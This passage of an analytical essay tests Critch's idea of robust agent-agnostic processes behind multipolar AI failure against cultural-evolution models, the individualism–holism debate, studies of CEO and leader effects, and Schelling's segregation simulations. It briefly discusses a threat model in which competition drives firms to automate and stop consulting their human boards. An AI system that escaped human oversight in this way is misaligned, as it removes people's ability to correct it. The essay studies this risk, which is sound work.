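The simulation contains no motives, so it shows that bad methods can spread without bad motives. It is harder to establish whether this has happened in real science. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 24 per cent. It did not rise despite decades of complaints from statisticians, but it did not fall either, although the model predicts a decline. Methods may already have been about as bad as journals would tolerate, or the complaints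 may have been just enough to offset the selection for worse methods.

In the model, selection has this effect only if publications determine who gets hired and carelessness produces more of them, so reforms could target either condition. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019) used a similar simulation to test reforms. The rate of false discoveries fell when funders chose at random among all proposals that met a standard of rigour, especially when journals also published more negative results.

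Some journals now accept a study before anyone knows its results, which removes the advantage of a positive finding. In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared psychology papers and found that 96 per cent of ordinary ones supported their first hypothesis, but only 44 per cent of those accepted in advance did. Authors may choose this route for riskier ideas, so advance acceptance may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that changing what journals reward can make a large difference to published results even if the scientists stay the same.

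*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* extends the argument to any competition that people judge by a stand-in for what they want, such as test scores for learning. Selection acts on practices, and a practice's fitness is its effect on the score. This is more precise than Critch's account of competitive pressure because it allows a harmful practice to spread through a company or profession even if no member, nor the organisation itself, is replaced.

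### Reconstruction instead of copying

All these models assume that learners acquire a practice more or less intact. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber and others reply that people usually rebuild it. For example, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) observe in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* that when a lecturer misspells a word, students taking notes tend to write it correctly. An experienced cook adapts a new recipe to his own taste from the start. Children hear people call many different shades "red", but most settle on much the same typical red because they have the same colour vision.

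Claidière and colleagues call the forms on which such changes converge attractors, and the approach is known as cultural attraction theory. For example, suppose people find five minutes a comfortable length for a story, and each retelling moves a story's length a fifth of the way towards that. After twenty retellings, a story that began at 20 minutes lasts 5.2 minutes, and one that began at 60 minutes lasts 5.6. The starting length and the identity of any one teller hardly matter. But if the tellers found twelve minutes comfortable, the same two stories would end up at 12.1 and 12.6 minutes.

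In *Culture without copying or selection* (2021), Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues tested the idea with simulations. They scattered 100 items over a square and repeatedly replaced them with altered versions of items picked at random. When the alterations tended towards the centre, the items gathered there and stayed, without accurate copying or selection of the best items. When the alterations were small but had no preferred direction, the items slowly drifted as a group. The model makes alterations smaller near the centre, so some of the stability there is built in. The simulations show that shared tendencies are enough to keep a culture stable, but they don't measure how strong such tendencies are in people.

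Experiments support both sides. In one common design, each participant learns something from the last and reproduces it for the next. Selection is impossible because everyone has exactly one successor, yet Nettle reports that regular grammar and familiar musical rhythms have emerged within a few generations. Evidence for selection comes from *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems* (Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues, 2014), in which four groups of eight people played a communication game. Models of selection explained most of the results. The players seemed to keep their own signs until they met a better one, and then adopted it.

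*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* argues that the two camps mainly study different aspects of the same process. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, replies that real differences remain, including over whether people learn mainly by imitation. Acerbi and colleagues offer two ways to tell selection from reconstruction in historical records. Larger populations should settle on a stable form faster under selection, whereas population size should make no difference under reconstruction. Copies should also resemble their models about equally closely throughout if selection is at work, but early versions should change much more than later ones if reconstruction is.

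The answer affects how agent-agnostic the process is. Under selection, a practice can spread among very different learners as long as they copy it well enough and the same practices win them followers. Under reconstruction, the control loop is inside the learners, who each correct the practice in the same direction. The result is therefore very robust to losing any one person, but it lasts only while newcomers share the tendencies of the people they replace. For example, Hawaiian has no r or s, and its speakers turned "Merry Christmas" into "Mele Kalikimaka", while Japanese speakers turned it into "Merī Kurisumasu". Almost any speaker of either language would have made much the same changes, but replacing the speakers of one with speakers of the other would have produced a different phrase.

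## Can a process without an agent explain an outcome?

A linguist might explain "Mele Kalikimaka" by the sounds of Hawaiian, but particular speakers changed the phrase. Methodological individualists hold that social scientists must explain outcomes through the actions and beliefs of individuals, so they would accept the linguist's explanation only as shorthand. Holists think that facts about wholes, such as institutions or markets, can properly explain some outcomes. The philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel identifies three periods when this debate was especially lively: around 1900, the 1950s, and the 1980s and 1990s. The debate matters for Critch because he explains human extinction by competitive pressure, which is not a person and cannot do anything by itself.

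### Only people act

Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* that sociologists should treat a state or a company only as a way in which particular people organise their actions. When a ministry refuses a permit, an official signs the letter, and only the official can have reasons that a sociologist could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* contrasts Weber's view with the older atomism of Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men springing up like mushrooms, with no ties to one another. Weber's view still leaves room for institutions, because his officials have superiors, careers and expectations about what others will do.

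Karl Popper argued that individualists can also explain results that nobody wants. Someone who hopes to buy a house cheaply in a small village raises prices there just by entering the market. Popper thought that the main task of social science was to trace such unintended effects, and that people who look for a hidden planner behind every misfortune have not begun that task.

His colleague John Watkins called an explanation "half-way" if it attributed one large-scale fact to another, such as inflation to full employment. A rock-bottom explanation would have to derive the inflation from people's beliefs, resources and relations with one another. In 1957 Watkins concluded that the people concerned could alter any social tendency if they wanted to and had the right information, a conclusion that seems to rule out Critch's stories.

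Watkins's principle, like Giddens's point about knowledge, is plausible if "the people concerned" are all the managers in the production web together, but not if they are any one manager. Critch's claim is about replacing or persuading only some of the managers, so he and Watkins can both be right.

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster applied individualism to Marxism. In the hostile review *how to make no sense of marx*, Ernest Mandel quotes Elster's description of explanation as "three-tiered". On this account, a social scientist first explains people's desires and beliefs by their causes, then their actions by those desires and beliefs, and finally the collective result by those actions.

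Elster's practical reason for wanting this much detail was that large-scale facts can be correlated without either causing the other. Suppose towns with more automated firms have weaker unions. Automation may have weakened the unions, or old steelworks may have closed, leaving the unions with fewer members and new automated firms with cheap buildings. A researcher who finds out what the workers and owners did can tell these explanations apart.

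### Elster against functional explanation

Individualists also worry that a theorist who credits "the system" with an outcome will end up giving the system a purpose. A functional explanation accounts for something by its benefits to a larger system. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* gives two famous cases, Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists to promote social solidarity and Marx's claim that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. Such explanations look odd because the benefit comes after the thing it is supposed to explain. Biologists can account for this, since hearts that pumped blood well helped animals to leave descendants with similar hearts. Elster asked what comparable process supports functional explanations of society.

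The benefits of a social phenomenon often don't explain why it exists. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* summarises Elster's discussion of "Malinowski's principle", named after the anthropologist, which holds that all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them. Elster rejected this principle and also a weaker version, which holds that if a phenomenon has beneficial consequences, they explain it. A benefit can be accidental. The Factory Acts may have helped mill owners as a class by keeping their workers healthier, but it doesn't follow that Parliament passed them for that reason.

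Some Marxists argued that when a government harms capitalists today, it does so to preserve capitalism in the long run. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster objected that a theorist can prove anything by choosing a convenient length of time. His deeper objection was that the theory assumes a hidden planner. If capitalists' reactions keep the government in line, those reactions should force it to drop the harmful policy before the benefit arrives. Only someone who plans ahead can accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

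This is a serious problem for Poulantzas's view of the state. The feedback Block described, the loss of investors' confidence, works quickly, so it cannot explain reforms that cost owners money at once and help them years later. Block would need something else, such as pressure from workers, to explain those.

Elster set five conditions for a good functional explanation. A practice must have a certain effect, and the effect must benefit some group. The people who carry out the practice must not intend the effect, and the group must not recognise where it comes from. Finally, the effect must keep the practice going through feedback that passes through the group. Theorists usually assume that this last condition holds instead of demonstrating it. Elster thought the argument that competition eliminates unprofitable firms was one of the few attempts in social science to meet it.

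### Cohen's consequence laws

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that researchers can know a functional explanation is true before they know how it works. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he argued that such explanations rest on "consequence laws", which have roughly this form:

If E would bring about F, then E occurs.

An example is the law that shoe factories grow if larger ones would make shoes more cheaply. It was already true before any factory grew that larger ones would be cheaper to run, so the law doesn't imply that a later event causes an earlier one. Researchers can test the law by comparing industries. If factories grow where size would cut costs and stay small where it would not, then the savings probably explain the growth, even if researchers don't know whether owners planned it, copied one another or drove small rivals out of business. Similarly, naturalists before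 Darwin had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly.

Cohen's argument supports Critch's way of reasoning, since Critch also predicts a result without knowing which steps will lead to it. Elster answered that a consequence law can hold by coincidence. For example, engineers who run an industry might build large factories out of professional pride and also invent machines that suit large factories. Size and savings would then be correlated across industries, even though the savings did not cause the growth.

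Cohen is right that a pattern across many cases is evidence, but as Elster argues, it is not enough. To support the explanation, a researcher has to show four things: that the practice produces the effect, that the effect changes something the practice depends on (such as money, members or votes), that this change makes the practice more likely to last or spread, and that the practice weakens where something blocks the change. The feedback must also arrive before people give the practice up. Syverson's study of concrete plants supplied evidence for the fourth condition, since inefficient plants survived more easily where builders had few others to choose from. Reformers also need this evidence to know which step to interrupt.

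In Critch's production web, automation has to benefit only the firm that adopts it, not society, which makes the feedback much easier to find. He writes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that competitive pressure doesn't "care" (the quotation marks are his) whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. An individualist can make the same point without that verb by saying that customers move to the faster firm whichever jobs it has automated.

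### Who got the A

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two holist claims. The first is that social scientists need explanations that refer to wholes. The second is that such explanations are sometimes sufficient without an account of what individuals did. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the second, as Elster does.

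The philosopher Alan Garfinkel (not the sociologist Harold Garfinkel) gave an example of the first in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A teacher decides in advance to give a class of 50 students one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. Her work alone doesn't explain this, because several students may have done the same. She got the A because her exam was the best and because the teacher had decided to award only one. If she had been ill, another student would have got it. The grading rule explains why exactly one student got an A, but not why it was Mary.

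Garfinkel's other well-known example concerns a rabbit killed by a fox. A biologist could explain the death by describing how the rabbit passed too close to that fox one afternoon. But if foxes are numerous, the rabbit would probably have met another soon afterwards. Unlike the account of that afternoon, the size of the fox population explains why the rabbit had so little chance of surviving.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit turned this idea into a general account. They describe a sealed glass flask that cracks when the water inside it boils. One molecule caused the crack by striking the glass hard enough to break a bond, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would do so. They say that the boiling "programs for" the crack, as a computer program ensures a result while electrical events in the machine produce it. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) explains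 that Jackson and Pettit give social structures the same role.

Jackson and Pettit (1992), in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, use the flask example to reject the assumption, which they find in Elster, that a more detailed explanation is better, other things being equal. They recommend using both explanations, because the detailed one identifies the molecule and an engineer can learn from the coarser one that the flask would have cracked anyway. But leaving out detail is not a virtue in every case. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers who praise abstract explanations only seem to agree, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

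The philosophers Christian List and Kai Spiekermann proposed a test for choosing between individual-level and higher-level explanations in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). They accept that all political phenomena result from individuals' attitudes and behaviour, but many different combinations of individuals can make up the same large-scale condition. Under their test, researchers need the higher-level explanation if the condition would still have its effect with a different combination, and should look to the individuals if it would not.

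The grading rule passes this test, because one student gets an A whoever takes the course. The immigration court in Miami fails it, at least for those Colombian applicants whose cases would have gone differently before another judge. The test therefore applies to one outcome at a time, so nobody can use it to show that holism is right about courts or markets in general.

Structures can pass the test either by forming people's attitudes, as Bourdieu thought French schools did, or by producing the outcome whatever those attitudes are, as competition does in Marx's account.

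### Agent-agnosticism relative to a set

List and Spiekermann's test makes it possible to state Critch's idea exactly. Let *s* be the structure and *O* the outcome. A line-up, *L*, specifies which agent fills each role, and *d* is a disturbance. A process is robust and agent-agnostic relative to a stated set of line-ups and a stated set of disturbances if two conditions hold:

- P(*O* | *s*, *L*, *d*) ≥ 1 − ε for every line-up and every disturbance in those sets, where ε is a small number such as 0.05.
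- Under some other feasible structure, *O* is much less likely with the same line-ups and disturbances.

In words, the outcome is nearly certain whichever of these agents are involved, and it depends on the structure. Without the second condition, any inevitable event would qualify. For example, everyone now working in a town's shops will be dead in 150 years, whoever they are, but their deaths don't depend on the structure of the retail trade. The set contains line-ups instead of single agents because replacing one person and replacing everybody can have very different results.

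Suppose ten delivery firms employ human dispatchers. Replacing them with software would save each firm £20,000 a year. Customers like the software's speed, so each automated firm also takes £10,000 a year of business from every firm that still relies on people. An owner with two automated rivals therefore loses £40,000 a year by keeping the dispatchers. Profit-seeking owners automate whenever it pays, while loyal owners will give up as much as £45,000 a year to keep their staff.

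| Profit-seeking owners among the ten | Yearly cost to each loyal owner once those firms automate | Firms automated in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £20,000 | 0 |
| 1 | £30,000 | 1 |
| 2 | £40,000 | 2 |
| 3 | £50,000 | 10 |
| 4 to 9 | £60,000 to £110,000 | 10 |

"The town will automate whoever owns the firms" is true of every line-up with at least three profit-seeking owners. If there are eight such owners, the town would still automate after loyal people bought out any five of them, but if there are only three, a single sale to a loyal owner leaves eight firms with human dispatchers.

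The claim that a process is agent-agnostic has no definite content until someone specifies the set of line-ups it covers. Any process with a predictable result is agnostic relative to a set containing only the actual line-up, but hardly any process is agnostic relative to every imaginable line-up, since one of these consists of ten owners who would rather go bankrupt than dismiss anyone. The important question is how far the set extends between these extremes.

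The outcome also depends on how many potential owners seek profit. If one in ten does and chance decides who buys the firms, the town has about a 7 per cent chance of automating completely. If half do, the chance is about 95 per cent. The market has the same rules in both cases, so a holist who explains the result by the market alone leaves out a fact about people, namely the share of potential owners who seek profit.

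An individualist who explains the outcome by the owners alone also leaves out the rules they compete under. If long contracts prevented customers from switching, keeping the dispatchers would cost £20,000 a year however many rivals automated. The same ten owners, three of them profit-seeking, would then end up with three automated firms instead of ten.

### Coleman's diagram

In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the American sociologist James Coleman used Weber's Protestant ethic to diagram what a complete explanation should contain. At the top, an arrow runs from Protestant doctrine to capitalism. Coleman thought this arrow needed three others beneath it. The first runs down from the doctrine to the values of individual believers, the second from their values to how they work and save, and the third back up from their behaviour to a capitalist economy. He found the last step the weakest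 in Weber, because many diligent people do not by themselves make up an economy with employers, workers and markets.

For the ten firms, the downward arrow is the cost that the market imposes on an owner who keeps the dispatchers. Each owner compares this cost with what the staff are worth to them and decides whether to keep them. The upward arrow is the combined effect of these decisions, which raises the cost for owners who have not yet automated. The explanation then has to repeat these steps from the higher cost. Coleman's diagram has no arrow from the outcome back to the start, although this feedback makes the process a control loop.

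One commenter on Critch's post asked what an automated chief executive loyal to its shareholders would actually decide as its company stopped benefiting people. Critch answered that the board would tell the software to stop consulting it because consultation slowed the company down, even though every board would wish the others would stop doing this. This is a better explanation than "competitive pressure" alone because researchers can check whether companies that stop consulting their boards win business from those that continue.

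### Where choice explains most

Economists and political scientists often fill in the middle of Coleman's diagram with rational choice theory, which assumes that people choose the best means to their goals. In "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that the theory, despite its apparent individualism, explains best where structure leaves people little choice. It explains the behavior of firms in competitive markets better than that of consumers, and the behavior of parties in competitive elections better than that of voters. Competition may drive a firm that ignores profit out of business, but a consumer can go on spending money foolishly for life.

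For example, suppose an economist wrongly assumes that the owners of all ten firms care only about profit, and predicts that every firm will automate. If the town has three profit-seeking owners, the prediction is correct, even though the economist is mistaken about the motives of the other seven. If it has only two, the prediction is wrong about eight of the ten firms.

If Satz and Ferejohn are right, we learn more about people's situation than about their characters when we predict their behavior accurately by assuming self-interest. It also follows that this assumption works less well where competition is weak. The large and lasting differences in productivity between firms suggest that many managers have considerable room to choose.

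A loyal owner with three automated rivals still has a little choice, because the owner can keep the dispatchers by paying £50,000 a year. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* argues that the philosophical question of how free the actor is matters little to sociologists, unlike the question of which level explains the other.

### Causes or questions

Garfinkel thought that many disputes about explanation come from people answering different questions. In his example, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs anything, but Sutton explains why he robs banks instead of, say, grocery shops.

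In much of their quarrel, individualists and holists are answering different questions. Mary's exam explains why she got the A instead of a classmate, and the grading rule explains why there was one A instead of five. The owner's breaking point explains why a loyal firm automated when it did, while the customers' freedom to switch explains why the loyal firms automated at all. Most holists, including List and Spiekermann, agree that only individuals act, so the two answers are compatible. Which one deserves more attention depends partly on what someone wants to change. Ross (2023) asks what could justify prioritizing structure over individual choice, or the reverse, and suggests that structure matters most as a constraint on people's options.

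Other parts of the disagreement are about causes. Whether automated firms take customers from the rest is a factual question, and Elster and Cohen would need the same evidence to answer it. How many owners would have to be replaced for the town to keep its dispatchers is also a factual question. Critch's comparison with chemistry and biology does not fit these disagreements, because one side must be wrong.

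## Does the outcome survive when the people are replaced?

Researchers have studied what happens when particular people leave, though they can't replace every manager in an economy to see whether it still automates. In laboratories, they have swapped the members of small groups one at a time. For companies and countries, they have relied mostly on illness and accidents, which remove leaders at unplanned times. These studies come closest to testing agent-agnosticism on real people, but most measure profits or economic growth rather than the direction an industry is moving.

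### An arbitrary norm in a dark room

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment based on an optical illusion. A stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people who judge it alone say on average that it has moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell seated newcomers with confederates who had agreed to say 15 or 16 inches. After each round of judgements, one member left and a new person joined. Eventually all the confederates had left, and later so had everyone who had met one.

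The early newcomers mostly went along with the confederates. Traces of the exaggerated norm survived for four or five generations after the last confederate left, but estimates kept falling back towards 4 inches, faster than Jacobs and Campbell had expected. Nobody lost anything by ignoring the norm, and what each newcomer saw suggested a smaller figure. The 4-inch estimate was the agent-agnostic outcome, because the groups returned to it regardless of who belonged to them, at least as long as the members had ordinary human eyesight.

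Lynne Zucker used the same illusion in 1977. In the first version of her experiment, she told participants only that they would be judging the light with another person. In the second, she told them that they belonged to an organisation, and in the third, the more experienced member also had the title of "Light Operator". Participants passed on the inflated estimates least faithfully in the first version and most faithfully in the third. Those who had learned from a Light Operator also held to the estimates more firmly when a new confederate contradicted them. The invented office made a personal opinion seem like part of the job, much as Weber thought people obey the office rather than its holder.

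Small differences in how faithfully each generation passes on a norm compound over time. Suppose a norm starts 12 inches above what people see, and each generation keeps 70 per cent of the excess. After five generations, only about 2 inches of the excess are left. If each generation keeps 95 per cent, more than 9 inches are left.

Zucker's participants had nothing at stake, and they may have assumed that the person with the title knew more about the light. But both experiments have an advantage over studies of real leaders, because the experimenters did not choose newcomers who already agreed with the norm.

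### How much varies with the chief executive

In 1972 the sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor examined 167 large American companies over twenty years. They first removed the differences in performance between years, then between industries, then between companies, and credited chief executives only with the remaining differences that coincided with their terms. These came to 6.5 per cent of the variation in sales and 14.5 per cent in profit margins. Many readers concluded that circumstances leave leaders little room to affect results, but Thomas (1988) argued that the study and its successors show that individual leaders do make a difference.

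Some of that share may be luck. In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza found that chief executives accounted for 17.7 per cent of the variation in return on assets (profit as a percentage of what a company owns). According to Carrier Management (2015), his data covered the 1,500 largest US firms from 1993 to 2012. When he replaced every company's results with random numbers, the executives still seemed to account for 13.3 per cent.

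Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and got 18.0 per cent from the real results and 11.0 per cent from random ones. The size of their sample explains the second figure. They had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms with 3,627 chief executives. Each of the 2,228 executives beyond one per firm gives the statistical model another number to adjust, and each adjustment absorbs on average about 1/20,348 of the variation in random results, so together they absorb about 11 per cent.

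Fitza subtracted the figure for random data from the figure for real data, which left about 4 per cent attributed to chief executives. This overcorrects, because random numbers consist entirely of noise and real profits do not. With a standard correction for the number of adjustable terms, Quigley and Graffin found that executives accounted for 13.0 per cent of the variation in the real data and none in the random data. A different model, which accounts for executives belonging to firms and firms to industries, gave 21.8 per cent for the real data and 0.1 per cent for the random data.

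Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of chief executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, regardless of method. His first set of random numbers was independent from year to year, but real luck can last for several years. A mining company that finds a rich seam may do well for five years, and whoever runs it during that time will look talented.

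Berry and Fowler's test in *Leadership or luck?* (2021) allows for luck of this kind. They keep each firm's or city's results in their real order, shuffle the order in which its leaders served, and check whether the true order fits the results better than the shuffled ones. Among American mayors, shuffled terms of office seemed to explain 61 per cent of the variation in city employment, and the real terms did no better than chance would predict. Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance, though they did find effects for national leaders and larger ones for sports coaches. In most settings their test reliably detects leader effects that account for 15 per cent of the variation but not those that account for 5 per cent, so it could have missed a modest effect of chief executives.

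### Managers who move, fall ill or die

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 senior managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager's first company had made one more acquisition a year than its circumstances predicted, the second made about half an acquisition a year more than predicted. Companies with managers in the top quarter had a return on assets about 3 percentage points higher than expected, and those with managers in the bottom quarter had a return about 3 points lower.

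A board that has already decided to buy other companies may look for a chief executive who likes doing so, in which case the board's policy led to the choice of manager. To check this, Bertrand and Schoar repeated their analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years early. The pattern almost disappeared, so the changes mostly came after the manager arrived. But a board could delay its plans until the new manager starts, and Bertrand and Schoar accept that companies do not pick managers at random.

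Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared company policies after chief executives left for different reasons. When the reasons were unconnected with the company's plans, its policies afterwards varied no more than usual. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), their summary of an earlier version, covers 8,615 firms and includes deaths, ill health and some ordinary retirements among these reasons. After other departures, policies changed unusually sharply, and more so where the board had a larger pool of candidates. Managers may therefore have their own styles, with the board choosing which style the company gets.

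Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by half a percentage point, or 5.8 per cent of its average level. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. Bennedsen and colleagues had reported in 2010 that Danish firms also did worse after a death in the chief executive's family, but not after the death of a board member.

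These results are weaker evidence against agent-agnosticism than they seem. A sick or grieving chief executive still holds the post, so the studies show what happens when someone fills a role badly for a while, not when someone else fills it. A bucket line also slows down when one person in it is ill, even if almost anyone could replace them.

When a chief executive dies, a replacement takes over. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. On average, share prices fell about 1 per cent relative to what investors would otherwise have expected, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell at least 13 per cent, and in another tenth they rose at least 11 per cent. Investors evidently thought some companies had lost an excellent leader and others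 had got rid of a poor one.

The investors were often right. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. Average profitability hardly changed, because gains at some companies cancelled out losses at others. An unchanged average is therefore poor evidence that the person did not matter. Fee and colleagues had looked at variability as well as averages, but Jenter and colleagues point out that Fee's study included only 109 deaths and combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness.

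### Leaders who die in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, applied the same idea to countries. They identified 57 national leaders since the Second World War who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death. They left out assassinations because they might be a response to economic trouble. In China, growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent afterwards.

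A single reversal like this may be a coincidence, so Jones and Olken tested whether growth changed more around leaders' deaths than at other times. It did, although growth was about as likely to rise as to fall. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (roughly the best sixth of leaders are at least this good) adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The estimate was 2.1 points for autocrats, and they detected no effect in democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was particularly strong in countries without political parties or without a legislature.

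A leader's sudden death might disrupt a government no matter who takes over, but Jones and Olken left out the year of the death, and their results generally held when they also left out the next year or two. The contrast between autocracies and democracies is less certain. In *Leader Value Added*, William Easterly and Steven Pennings estimated the contribution of every national leader since 1950 to growth, and found that these contributions varied at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. Growth varies more in autocracies, but they attribute less of that variation to leaders. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test, however, supports Jones and Olken.

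### When successors resemble their predecessors

Jones and Olken's model also shows why a missing effect is hard to interpret. Under their assumptions, the variance of the change in growth across a leader's death is:

2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

- σ² is the variance of growth from year to year for reasons unrelated to the leader.
- T is the number of years before and after the death, here five.
- θ is the effect of a leader's quality on growth.
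- s² is the variance of quality among the people who become leaders.
- ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of the successor.

The first term is luck, and the second comes from changing the leader. If all leaders are equally good, s² is zero. If every successor is a copy of the previous leader, ρ is one. In either case the second term is zero, however large θ is, so a researcher will find no effect of leaders even if a different kind of leader would have transformed the country.

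The estimate of 1.5 points assumes that the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated. If the correlation were 0.75, the same data would imply an effect twice as large.

Companies have the same problem. Suppose a board always appoints as chief executive a former finance director who promises to cut costs, and each one does. Differences between chief executives then explain none of the variation in the company's policy. This could be because competition would force anybody to cut costs, or because the board never appoints anybody who wouldn't. If competition is the reason, an outsider would soon start cutting costs too, but if the board's choices are the reason, whoever gains control of the board can change the policy. Berry and Fowler acknowledge this difficulty, and note that finding no effect does not mean a company could put a random person in charge without consequences.

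These studies test only the groups of people that the usual selection process allows. Cases in which outsiders interfere with that process are more informative. Jenter and colleagues cite a study by Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger of German companies that had to dismiss their Jewish executives under the Nazis. The companies' share prices, dividends and returns on assets fell. Suitable replacements were evidently in limited supply, even for large firms.

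A finding that chief executives account for a large share of the differences between companies would not refute Critch either. Suppose half the companies in an industry have leaders who automate 4 per cent of the work each year, and the other half have leaders who automate 6 per cent. The leaders account for all the differences between the companies, yet every company is fully automated within 25 years. Studies of this kind usually remove whatever all companies have in common in a given year before they measure anyone's influence. This removes the shared trend that Critch is trying to explain, which the leaders may or may not have caused.

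### Where individuals matter more, and AI companies

Individual leaders seem to matter most where few people can overrule them. This is true of autocrats without legislatures. Bennedsen and colleagues found that leaders had large effects in family firms and firms without boards. Jenter and colleagues' results for sudden deaths suggest that founders and the heads of small or newly listed companies also matter more.

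| Company or chief executive | Average change in share price around a sudden death |
|---|---|
| Young founders | −5.9% |
| Old founders | +7.0% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% |
| Listed within the past six years | −4.0% |
| Listed for longer | +0.7% |

Start-ups depend on their founders even more. Jenter and colleagues review studies in Norway and the United States which found that an entrepreneur's death greatly reduced a young company's growth and chances of survival. This fits Arthur's model, in which a single choice can affect the result only before lock-in.

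Fast-changing work may have a similar effect. In Denmark, a chief executive's illness did more damage in rapidly growing industries and in those with highly educated staff. Dessein and Santos offer a possible reason in *Managerial Style and Attention*. In their model, managers in a complex environment can attend to only a few things and concentrate on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise lead to very different companies.

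Many of these conditions hold at today's leading AI companies. Founders still run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was back within a week. The technology changes quickly, and binding rules on what the companies may build are few and recent. But the companies are no longer small, and they compete hard for customers and staff. A new chief executive could probably still considerably change how cautiously one of them tests its models or which products it sells.

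It is much less clear that the industry would change course, because rivals could take over any work that one company gave up. The leaders of these companies are also a selected group, since someone who thinks nobody should build very powerful AI is unlikely to found a company to build it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, and then built competing models. Competition may have left them no alternative if they wanted any influence, or they may have agreed with their former colleagues that building such models was worthwhile. Appointing a leader who did not share that belief would help show which explanation is right, but no leading AI company has yet done so.

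## Simulations as a test of agent-agnostic claims

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow stated rules and the researcher observes the collective result. Unlike in a real economy, the researcher can keep the structure fixed and change all the agents at once. Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories were a model of this kind. A simulation can show that an outcome requires less of its agents than theorists had assumed, or that it disappears with kinds of agents nobody had thought to try, but it cannot establish what real people will do.

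### Schelling's segregation model

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), the economist Thomas Schelling examined how much racial segregation could result from individual choices alone. He found that people who only want to avoid being outnumbered can end up living almost entirely among their own group.

In a small example of the same kind, twelve households, six of type A and six of type B, live around a pond. Each has four neighbours, two on each side, and is content if at least two of them are of its own type. Discontented households take turns, in order, to move to the nearest gap where they would be content (clockwise if two are equally near), and the others shift along to make room. At first the types alternate, so everyone is content. Then two next-door neighbours swap houses.

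| Event | Households in order round the pond | Discontented |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | 0 |
| The fifth and sixth swap | A B A B B A A B A B A B | 4 |
| The third moves | A B B B A A A B A B A B | 2 |
| The eighth moves | A B B B A A A A B B A B | 3 |
| The first moves | B B B A A A A A B B A B | 2 |
| The ninth moves one place along | B B B A A A A A B B A B | 2 |
| The eleventh moves | B B B A A A A A A B B B | 0 |

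The two types now live in separate halves. On average, three quarters of each household's neighbours are of its own type, though no household asked for more than half. Each move made the mover content but changed the neighbourhood for others, including some who had been content.

The divided pattern is also more robust than the alternating one. If two households swap across the boundary between the halves, a single move restores the division, whereas the same disturbance destroyed the alternating pattern. Everyone is content in both patterns, but the control loop, which consists of the households' own moves, protects only the divided one.

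Schelling placed 70 stars and zeros in a random line and counted each as content if at least half of its eight nearest neighbours were the same symbol. At first 26 were discontented. After two rounds of moves all were content, the line had formed six solid blocks, and 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike. He then scattered 138 pieces over a board of 208 squares, where a piece's neighbours were those on the eight squares around it. The order of moves strongly affected where the clusters formed but had much less effect on how segregated the board became.

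He also changed what the pieces wanted, which tests agent-agnosticism directly.

| What each piece wants | Result |
|---|---|
| At least half of its neighbours alike | At least four like neighbours for each unlike one |
| At least about a third alike | Fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for each unlike one |
| Three alike in the eight surrounding squares, whoever has the others | About three like neighbours for each unlike one |
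| Between three and six alike out of eight | A mixed pattern, which takes many more moves to reach |

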